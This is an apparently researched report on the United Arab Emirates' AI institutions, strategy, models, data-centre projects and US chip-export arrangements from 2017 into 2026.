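# The United Arab Emirates as an AI power and governance actor, 2017 to 2025

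## How the UAE organised itself for AI from 2017

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf. In October 2017 it became the first country to appoint a minister for artificial intelligence. Over the next eight years its leaders wrote a national AI strategy, founded an AI university and a state research institute, built up the technology company G42, and set up a fund, MGX, to invest in AI firms and infrastructure. By 2025 they had also agreed with the United States on a plan for one of the largest data-centre sites outside the US. The minister is a federal official who works closely with the ruler of Dubai, but most of the money and institutions came from Abu Dhabi.

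### The federation and its motive

Each of the seven emirates has a hereditary ruler. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2020* (2020) explains that the rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which picks a president and vice-president from among its members, and that the president appoints the prime minister and cabinet. By convention, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is president and the ruler of Dubai is prime minister. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) adds that Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate and the richest in natural resources, leads the federation in practice. No elected body can block the rulers. Political parties are illegal, and a limited pool of voters chooses half the members of a federal council that only gives advice. The rulers can therefore act quickly. In 2024, for example, Abu Dhabi's ruler created the emirate's AI council by issuing a law himself.

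Nearly every official text on AI expresses the wish for an industry to follow oil. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, based on a late 2024 visit by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes "enormous bets" on AI as a way to diversify the economy. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was blunter at a Dubai conference in October 2026, where he said the country could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

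### A minister with an office but no ministry

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, named Omar bin Sultan Al Olama, then 27, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in a cabinet reshuffle. Al Olama had been deputy director of future development in the Prime Minister's Office and ran the World Government Summit, an annual conference in Dubai, according to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*. Sheikh Mohammed said he wanted the UAE to become the "world's most prepared country" for AI. Earlier that week, the government had launched its first AI strategy, a brief plan to improve its own performance, which it hoped would reduce traffic accidents and chronic disease and make energy plants run better.

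A minister of state sits in the cabinet but usually has no ministry. The UAE Government (2025) describes Al Olama's responsibilities as aims: to improve government performance by investing in AI tools, to raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP, and to make the country a reference point for remote work. The list includes no legal power to license, inspect or forbid anything. Al Olama writes in the foreword to the national strategy that a new minister sets a direction and must "orchestrate the vision set by the leadership".

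His standing still grew, mostly through further appointments. The UAE Cabinet's official biography, *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, records that his portfolio expanded to include the digital economy and remote work in July 2020, and that he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office in 2023. The latter post gave him close access to the prime minister and probably matters more than his ministerial title. He also chairs the federal AI and Blockchain Council and the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy, and is deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. The biography lists only one role at an Abu Dhabi AI institution, a seat on a university advisory board.

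The UAE had no agency charged with drafting AI and data legislation until June 2026, when Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, headed by Al Olama. *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (Ata, 2026) reports that the authority answers directly to the cabinet and absorbs the minister's AI Office, the Emirates Data Office and the digital-government arm of the telecoms regulator. Abu Dhabi's leaders also have a role in federal AI policy. In November 2026 Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a UAE vice-president and member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family, chaired a meeting of the federal Ministerial Council for AI and Development, according to *برئاسة منصور بن زايد.. "الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية" يستعرض عدداً من البرامج* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026).

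### The National AI Strategy 2031

Al Olama's main product in his first term was the UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, whose references to current events place it in late 2018. Its main goal is to make the UAE a world leader in AI by 2031, but only in areas where the country already has unusual assets or opportunities. The UAE would begin as a test bed, inviting foreign firms to run pilots, and move over time from adopting AI to "building and exporting it". The plan has eight objectives.

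| Objective | Named programmes | Figures attached |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a reputation as an AI destination | "UAI" brand, with a seal of approval at four levels | None |
| 2. Deploy AI in priority sectors | Funding or brokering of proof-of-concept pilots | Up to AED 335 billion in extra output |
| 3. Develop a fertile ecosystem | AI Network, Applied AI Accelerator, incentives for overseas companies | An existing AED 2 billion innovation fund |
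| 4. Adopt AI in government services | National AI Challenges, AI and Blockchain Council | None |
| 5. Attract and train talent | Public courses, student and civil-service training | One third of STEM graduates a year; all senior officials |
| 6. Bring in research capability | National Virtual AI Institute, Key Thinkers Program, AI Library | None |
| 7. Provide data and infrastructure | Data-sharing programme, secure data infrastructure | None |
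| 8. Ensure governance and regulation | Governance review, expert roundtables, an intergovernmental panel | None |

The priority sectors are energy, logistics and transport, tourism, healthcare, and cybersecurity. The government chose some of them for their potential economic gain from AI. It estimated this gain at AED 136 billion in services and trade, which helped put tourism on the list, and AED 91 billion in resources and utilities. The estimate for logistics was only AED 19 billion, but the country already had Dubai's airport and the port of Jebel Ali. The government included healthcare for niches such as rare diseases and a planned genome-sequencing programme in Dubai, and cybersecurity as a "strategic imperative".

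The UAE Government calculated the AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) by assuming that every industry automates as far as existing technology allows, which would raise output by 26 per cent. The figure is therefore a ceiling rather than a forecast. The consultancy PwC had separately estimated that AI would add AED 353 billion to GDP by 2030, and the strategy's own commentary calls the closeness of the two numbers "almost a coincidence", since the methods differ. Nobody will be able to check the target directly in 2031, because national accounts record only what the economy produced, and someone would still have to estimate what it would have produced without AI.

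The training targets are easier to test. One is to give extra AI training each year to a third of the country's graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), about 2,000 students. The other is to train every official at director-general level and above. One reason for the focus on officials was that around 70 per cent of employed Emiratis work in the public sector. The strategy cites an estimate that automation could affect about 125,000 jobs held by nationals in administration and government.

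There is little evidence of progress, and it shows activity more than results. The government counted over 5,000 residents who took introductory training in the summer of 2018. By June 2026 it had launched a programme aimed at 80,000 federal employees, according to a Gulf News headline that ran alongside the report by Ata. Neither number shows whether the two training targets have been met. The goal of world leadership has no measure of success, although the strategy praises Singapore for backing its own technology brand with regular indicators of progress. The AI and Blockchain Council oversees the plan, and Al Olama chairs the council, so the minister in effect reviews his own strategy.

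### Compute, models and licences

In Objective 7 of the strategy, the government promised infrastructure, meaning shared data sets and secure places to store them. The strategy doesn't mention AI chips or data centres, which within a few years became the main things the UAE was trying to obtain.

*Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, for training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, until it performs well, and running it means using the trained model. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often measure a mix of chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute. Builders measure a data centre's size by its electrical power, in *megawatts* (MW) or *gigawatts* (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, somewhat less than the output of one reactor at the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant.

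An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Falcon models from Abu Dhabi are the UAE's best-known examples.

Chips are harder to obtain than models, even for a Gulf state with plenty of money and energy, because buying them depends on American permission. American companies design most advanced chips, and selling them to the UAE has required an *export licence*, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The rules are meant to prevent *diversion*, which happens when controlled chips, or the use of them, reach a party they are meant to exclude, such as a Chinese company. The magazine Phenomenal World (2026) describes the Biden administration's framework for chip exports as an attempt to protect strategic technologies and contain China's rise. President Trump rescinded that framework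 in May 2025, on the day he landed in Riyadh for a tour of the Gulf.

### Who holds the money and the machines

The central figure in Abu Dhabi is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president. He is the UAE's national security adviser and deputy ruler of the emirate, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*. He also controls G42, a conglomerate founded in 2018, whose businesses range from biotechnology to surveillance, according to TIME's *Sheik Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan*. Gulf Business' *HH Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed Al Nahyan* reports that he also chairs MGX, the state holding company ADQ, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, among others, and puts the assets under his control at more than $1.4 trillion. Most of that money is not set aside for AI, since $1 trillion of it belongs to the Investment Authority, which invests the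 emirate's savings. But the man who runs the country's leading AI company also has a say over some of the largest pools of capital in the world.

In January 2024 the president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, established the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council to develop and carry out the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. He made Sheikh Tahnoon its chairman, which put him in charge of policy as well. The announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*, ties the council to a "post-hydrocarbon economy" and names the other members, who did not include Al Olama. Among them were Peng Xiao of G42; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala; and Faisal Al Bannai, then head of the government council that oversees the emirate's research institute.

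Seven weeks later the council created MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the policymaking council, MGX and G42. The president reappointed the council with new members in February 2025. *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025), by the law firm Akin, lists regulation among the council's roles.

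Abu Dhabi also has two research bodies. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, is named after the president. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), founded in 2020, belongs to the emirate's government and makes the Falcon models. Together they gave the country a much more solid research base than the "virtual" institute and visiting thinkers of the federal strategy.

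The only funding the federal strategy names is the Mohammed bin Rashid Innovation Fund, which has AED 2 billion (about $545 million) for local innovators of all kinds. MGX raised $49 billion for a single AI-focused fund in 2026, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*, and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. MGX's fund is roughly ninety times as large. The two funds have different purposes, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

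Compute is just as concentrated. G42 leads the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW data-centre project in Abu Dhabi whose first phase is the 1 GW Stargate UAE. These figures come from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), written after a visit sponsored by the UAE embassy in Washington. Booth (2025) reports that President Trump and Emirati officials unveiled the ten-square-mile site in May 2025. The federal strategy does not assign the AI Office a data centre to run.

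None of this proves a rivalry between Dubai and Abu Dhabi. A 2026 Atlantic Council study, produced with funding from Google, describes a single state-directed model that combines vision statements, sovereign wealth, a few national champions and a quick bureaucracy. On that reading, the federal minister provides much of the vision and the public face, while Abu Dhabi provides the capital and the national champions.

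### Timeline, 2017 to 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid appoints Al Olama as minister of state for AI |
| 2018 | G42 begins business in Abu Dhabi; the federal government writes the National AI Strategy 2031 |
| 2019 | Abu Dhabi founds MBZUAI |
| 2020 | Abu Dhabi founds TII; Al Olama's portfolio grows to include the digital economy and remote work |
| 2023 | TII releases its first open-weight Falcon models; Al Olama becomes director general of the Prime Minister's Office |
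| January 2024 | Abu Dhabi's ruler establishes the AI council under Sheikh Tahnoon |
| March 2024 | The council creates MGX |
| April 2024 | Microsoft announces a $1.5 billion investment in G42 |
| February 2025 | Abu Dhabi's ruler appoints new members to the AI council |
| May 2025 | The United States rescinds the Biden-era chip framework; President Trump and Emirati officials unveil the AI campus |

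The Microsoft investment drew the UAE into what Gunia, in *Oil-rich Abu Dhabi wants to be an AI leader*, called a global power struggle over technology. Since then, disputes have intensified over whether the country builds AI itself or mainly hosts and finances what others build, whether the United States should sell it advanced chips given its ties to China, and whether its ministers and councils govern AI or mainly promote it.

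## Does the UAE build AI, or host and finance it for others?

The UAE does all three, on very different scales. Two Abu Dhabi institutions have trained language models and given them away since 2023. G42 is building a data-centre site whose main user will be OpenAI, and MGX has bought stakes in several leading American AI companies. People who call the country a builder cite the models, while those who call it a host point out that the chips, software and customers at its largest site are nearly all American. Others think its influence comes mainly from money.

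### The models made in Abu Dhabi

Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, made the case for building AI in a September 2026 announcement (MBZUAI, 2026), calling the UAE a country that "decided to build AI rather than wait for it". He argued that progress depends on the ability to examine and improve the technology, which a customer who only rents access to a model can't do. A small state has another reason to want its own models, since no foreign supplier can switch off a model that runs on the state's own servers.

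TII supplied the first evidence. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2023 many developers thought that web pages needed to be supplemented with curated sources such as books and papers. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo and colleagues (2023) set out to show that web text alone would be enough if it was cleaned thoroughly. They took Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, blocked unwanted addresses, extracted the main text of each page, kept only the English, and discarded spam and repetitive writing. Then they removed near-copies of documents and repeated passages. The process removed close to 90 per cent of the original documents and left about five trillion tokens. Models trained on this text beat models trained on a well-known curated collection. Several of the researchers worked for LightOn, a French company.

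*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) describes the models that followed. TII trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 1.5 trillion tokens, the 40-billion version on 1 trillion and the 180-billion version on 3.5 trillion, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud for the largest. When the 180-billion version came out in September 2023, it scored 68.7 on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, against 67.4 for Meta's Llama 2. TII ranked it among the three best language models in the world, which was generous because OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. Still, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi briefly had the strongest open-weight model. TII at first asked commercial users of Falcon-40B for a royalty, but within days it switched to Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. For the 180-billion version,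 it kept a restriction on companies that wanted to sell hosted access.

TII then turned to smaller models. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo et al., 2025) presents a family of models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. Each layer combines attention, which compares every token with earlier ones and requires a lot of computation on long texts, with a state-space component, which carries forward a running summary of fixed size. TII reported that the largest version matched models twice its size, including Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

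MBZUAI built its best-known model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B. The university launched it with G42 in September 2025, having already released models for Arabic, Hindi and Kazakh, and a general model called K2-65B. K2 Think is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a problem in steps before it answers. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe how they fine-tuned Qwen on a public collection of worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to nearly 92,000 problems that a program could check. When a user asks a question, another model drafts a plan, K2 Think writes three answers, and an outside model picks the best. K2 Think runs on hardware from Cerebras, an American chip company, at about 2,000 tokens a second, ten times the usual speed.

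The team's own measurements show how much K2 Think owed to others' work. After training on the worked solutions, the model solved about 79 per cent of the problems in the mathematics competition AIME 2024 on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning then improved the result by only 5 per cent, whereas the same training applied directly to Alibaba's model improved its result by nearly 40 per cent. The university advertised K2 Think as a match for much larger systems, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some test problems had appeared in the training data, and that taking the best of three answers gave it an unfair advantage over rivals that had one try.

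MBZUAI soon replaced the Chinese base. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters that the university's Institute of Foundation Models trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. The following month the institute rebuilt K2 Think on this model and called the result "fully sovereign" in *K2 Think V2* (2026). The description is fair if it means that MBZUAI controlled every stage of training, but the university also used foreign tools. A model from the French company Mistral wrote roughly 950 billion words of the practice questions and answers in K2-V2's training text.

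The institute's current flagship, K2 Horizon, is a family of six models released in September 2026 under Apache 2.0. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. MBZUAI announced that every model came with its data and code, but the model card for the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, lists the training data and training code for later release.

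On the institute's published scores, K2 Horizon matches or beats Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 17 tests with results for both. It beats GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with twice as many parameters, on 3 of 17. In outside testing, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives it 31 points on a general index, where the median for large open-weight models is 18. The smaller models are less convincing. MBZUAI called its 32-billion-parameter version one of the most capable of its type, but Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* reports that an early checkpoint scored 36.6 per cent on a test of working in a computer terminal, compared with 79.8 per cent for a slightly smaller Alibaba model.

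The leading open-weight models are now Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest, and Chinese developers made all of the top twelve models. Neither K2 Horizon nor any Falcon model is among them. Falcon-H1 is too small for the list, so its absence tells us little about its quality, but it does show that TII no longer competes at the model size that made it well known.

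A rough calculation suggests why the UAE fell back from its 2023 position. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Falcon-180B needed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and K2-V2, two years later, about 5 × 10²⁴. Compute rose by about a third between the two models, while the leading laboratories were multiplying theirs. The UAE can build good models, but these figures suggest it hasn't yet trained one with anything like the compute it is preparing to host.

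### Who does what at Stargate UAE

The case for calling the UAE a host rests mainly on Stargate UAE, the 1 GW first phase of the campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The division of labour below comes from Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data centre directory.

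| Part of the project | Who provides it |
|---|---|
| Land, capital and hosting | The UAE, through G42 |
| Design and construction | Probably Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary |
| Chips | Nvidia makes them; G42 probably owns them |
| Cloud services, software and models | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms |
| Main user | OpenAI |

The U.S. and UAE governments partly settled in advance who could use the site's compute. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that the compute would be reserved for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. Emirati laboratories could presumably still rent some from these companies, as customers at a site their own country paid for.

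Chavez calls this arrangement "hybrid sovereignty". Gulf governments fund and own the buildings, which lets them claim control, while US firms control the cloud operations, advanced chips and models. Full sovereignty would mean national authority over all of these. Microsoft runs its own cloud inside G42's data centres under the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, an unpublished security contract between the two companies that provides for a joint compliance committee and arbitration in London. Stargate UAE, the other big Emirati deal, had no such contract when Chavez wrote. Gulf states had options besides hosting for American operators. Saudi Arabia has gone further towards independence in one project, in which the state company Humain is to own and operate data centres full of Nvidia chips itself.

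G42 rents out buildings, but it also runs a cloud business, Core42. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, Core42 operates chips in the UAE, the United States and Africa and plans sites in France and Italy, and Microsoft is G42's biggest customer. G42 told CSIS researchers that it wanted 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its Microsoft agreement outlined. Peng Xiao's hope of exporting intelligence in place of energy fits this business better than it fits Falcon or K2. A cloud operator needs skilled engineers and customers, but it can prosper without making a leading model.

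The UAE and its American partners also depend on each other. Chavez argues that the UAE's legal authority over the land and buildings could override American influence, whatever the parties intended. He also warns that an operator could gradually add a few thousand chips, some cooling and another building until the site is something US officials never reviewed. Neither has happened, and because US firms run the software, seizing the site would probably leave the UAE with expensive hardware but without OpenAI's models, which would make a takeover easier to threaten than to carry out.

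### What MGX's money buys

MGX announced at its founding that it would invest in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, and core AI technologies and applications. It has since invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In January 2025 OpenAI named MGX, SoftBank, Oracle and itself as the initial equity funders of Stargate in the United States. In October 2025 MGX and partners led by the asset manager BlackRock agreed to buy all of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion. MGX has also increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris whose main tenant is Mistral. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) interprets this as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems.

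These holdings carry different rights. Buying a whole data-centre company gives the buyers control over where to build and whom to serve, although MGX shares that control with its partners. A minority stake in a developer gives much less control. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring left the power to appoint its directors with a non-profit foundation. When OpenAI launched the American Stargate venture, it gave SoftBank financial responsibility and kept operational responsibility for itself. Microsoft gained more influence through its investment in the Emirati company G42, which came with a board seat and a say in how G42 handles American technology.

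The argument that capital is power doesn't depend on formal rights, though. Chavez writes that Gulf money could pull US companies towards Emirati priorities, for instance by making them quieter about human rights or more willing to put chips abroad than at home. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in a July 2025 memo to staff that WIRED published. He thought Gulf investors could gain "soft power" through the prospect of funding later rounds, and that Anthropic should take their money only if it could do so without making such concessions in return. MGX took part in an Anthropic funding round in February 2026.

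There is little evidence so far that MGX has changed what any developer does, though such influence is hard to see from outside because a company that avoids offending an investor leaves no record of it. There is clearer evidence that MGX and the other Abu Dhabi funds have secured the UAE a place in the industry's plans. OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as pairing a cluster in Abu Dhabi with Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the United States.

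### Can the campus open on time?

The hosting plan is still mostly unrealized. In its update of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI put the power available to chips at Stargate UAE at 0 MW. It projected 200 MW for December 2026, with compute equal to about 253,000 H100 chips, and the full 1 GW for January 2028. OpenAI had promised the first 200 MW for 2026, and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) repeated that date in late October.

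Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows two partly built data-centre buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch estimated their completion by comparing them with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself more than a year late. Later reports describe progress but give no completion date. Al Attar (2025), in *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy*, saw cranes and long, low buildings going up in December 2025, and Just Security wrote in July 2026 that satellite imagery suggested work was continuing despite the war. Just Security also found that connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average before the war. Contractors began clearing the Stargate site in June 2025, so at that pace the first buildings would be ready around April 2027. A December 2026 opening would be fast even for peacetime, and a delay of some months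 wouldn't by itself mean the project had failed.

The war with Iran began in February 2026. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed the site on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

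Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plan as a result, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt would go ahead at the original site with added protection. The other 4 GW would probably be spread across several sites around the country, some of them underground, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The designers are adding missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment and backup cooling. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's specifics under continuous review. It did not deny a redesign, so the two accounts are compatible. Scattered sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but they would suit running models better than training very large ones, which is easier when the chips are close together.

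Protection adds to the cost of the first gigawatt, and estimates vary widely even without it. Reuters gives $30 billion and Epoch AI $37.9 billion, while Chavez estimated about $14.4 billion, assuming it would hold around 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chavez's figure looks too low, because Just Security estimates that 35,000 such chips fill a 100 MW data centre, which implies about 350,000 for a gigawatt. Just Security's model of data-centre economics also shows that the UAE's advantage has become thin. Returns there would probably fall below those in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs (excluding computing equipment) by a tenth and added yearly insurance of 0.5 per cent of capital spending.

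Electricity is a slower constraint. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of current national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant now supplies the same share, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. Homes and businesses already use Barakah's output, so the campus would need roughly the same amount of new generation. The Commerce Department's announcement mentions nuclear, solar and gas power. Gas and solar plants are quicker to build than reactors, so they will probably have to supply most of the increase.

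The UAE also imports most of its specialists. Just Security cites an estimate that only around 15 per cent of the country's AI talent studied there, compared with over 50 per cent in Singapore and Saudi Arabia, nearly 70 per cent in the United States and over 90 per cent in Israel. Foreign staff can leave a war zone more easily than citizens can. MBZUAI has partly avoided this problem by opening offices where researchers live. Its model institute has offices in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley, and Middle East AI News describes the Silicon Valley office, in Sunnyvale, as its anchor. K2 Horizon is therefore an Emirati-funded and Emirati-owned model built by an international workforce.

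### What would settle the dispute

The best test is who gets to use the compute. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, could repeat all of K2-V2's initial training in well under a day. Even a small share of that capacity, if reserved for MBZUAI or TII, would let them train far larger models than they have so far. In July 2026 the US lifted most limits on chip sales to the UAE, which also made it easier for G42 to buy chips outright for Emirati laboratories. If a model from Abu Dhabi then reached the top of the open-weight rankings, and its makers published where they trained it and on whose chips, there would be a strong case that the UAE builds AI. If OpenAI and other American firms take nearly all the capacity for several years, it will be hard to dispute that the UAE is a host.

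A change in G42's ownership could make the answer less clear. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American investors. The UAE's main builder of data centres would then be foreign-owned, and its best claim to build AI itself would rest on a university and a government laboratory. For MGX, the useful evidence would be its shareholder agreements, especially any terms that give it board seats, vetoes or guaranteed access to compute and models.

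## Should the United States sell the UAE advanced AI chips?

The Biden and Trump administrations both allowed American AI chips into the UAE, but differed over who could own the chips and what conditions the owners had to meet. In 2024 the Commerce Department approved shipments to a site that Microsoft ran, with detailed limits on who could use the site. Since July 2026 the department has let G42 buy as many chips as it likes without a licence, at least until April 2027.

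### G42's Chinese ties

The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 by requiring exporters to get a licence. A year later it extended the requirement to the UAE and dozens of other countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting the chips elsewhere.

G42's ties to China gave officials particular reason for caution. It had extensive links with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and with the genetics company BGI, according to Fortune (2024), and it used equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that a House committee on China found ties between G42 and several Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. G42 promised to remove the Huawei hardware and gave up its Chinese investments. Bloomberg then reported that those investments had been taken over by a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also controls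 G42.

*American National Security for Sale*, a minority staff report from Senate Banking Democrats, repeats a more serious allegation from press accounts, that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. The Financial Times headline it cites refers to "UAE technology", so the American origin is less certain than the report suggests. According to Digitimes, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi has said that the company's technology complies fully with US rules and that it began talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure.

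### What the Microsoft agreement requires

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in return for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The two companies also signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) says they wrote in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft executives described some of its unpublished terms to Reuters, whose story Free Malaysia Today ran as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

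G42 must check who is using Microsoft's technology and may not let Chinese firms use it to train AI models. Chavez describes a joint compliance committee where the companies can deal with problems. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft could then seize G42's assets in many countries without going through the UAE's courts.

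The companies had not decided how to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters). Smith said Microsoft was considering several options, including a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre for chips and weights, with restricted entry. Nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and Smith thought a solution was at least a year away.

The agreement also relied on assurances that each company gave its own government, because the two governments made no direct agreement with each other about sensitive technology. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, complained that Congress had received no comprehensive briefing. The House China Select Committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead. Enforcement depends largely on Microsoft, which owns part of G42 and so has commercial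 reasons to avoid a public dispute.

Chips still needed an export licence, which let the government set its own terms. According to Axios' sources, the licence it approved in September 2024 required Microsoft to keep out anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China, anyone physically in China and anyone on the US trade blacklist. It also prohibited training models for people from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. These limits were more specific than anything Microsoft had disclosed about its contract with G42, and the Commerce Department could enforce them itself.

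### How many chips?

President Biden's final chip framework, issued in January 2025, placed the UAE in the middle of three tiers and capped its imports. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. The same week, the US and the UAE reached a preliminary deal. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it covered up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies. House Oversight Democrats (2026) described the deal as a decision to approve 500,000 chips, but every shipment still needed a licence.

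Those licences came slowly. In October 2025 the department approved sales for American companies such as Oracle, but G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November the department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. For G42, this was about a third of the yearly number it had sought. Just Security reports that officials pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before they approved the sales, and that they attached security and reporting requirements. The first batch had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

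These numbers are hard to compare because the sources count different things. Microsoft, for example, converts its chips into equivalents of the A100, an older Nvidia model. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* gives the size of a second batch in the same unit.

| Shipment or quota | Figure | What counts as a chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Biden-era licences | 21,500 | A100 equivalents, from a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips | Microsoft |
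| Preliminary deal, May 2025 | 500,000 a year | "Advanced" chips, model unspecified | Senate Banking Democrats |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 60,400 | A100 equivalents, supplied as newer GB300s | ARY News |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | Blackwell processors | Just Security |
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | GB300s, a Blackwell product | Senate Banking Democrats |

An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100. Microsoft's total of 81,900 therefore comes to about 26,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

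Just Security's estimate implies 350,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt. At that rate, G42 would take three and a half years to fill 1 GW with its quota of 100,000 chips a year, while the American companies, with 400,000 a year, would take ten and a half months. The whole 5 GW campus would need 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years' supply at the full quota of 500,000 a year. Each period would be half as long if officials were counting Nvidia's GB300 modules, which contain two Blackwell processors each.

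### What changed in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, upgraded the UAE to Country Group A:5, alongside many close American allies. Membership normally exempts a whole country from the licence requirement for AI chips, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only a list of buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

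| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence; no expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence; no expiry date |
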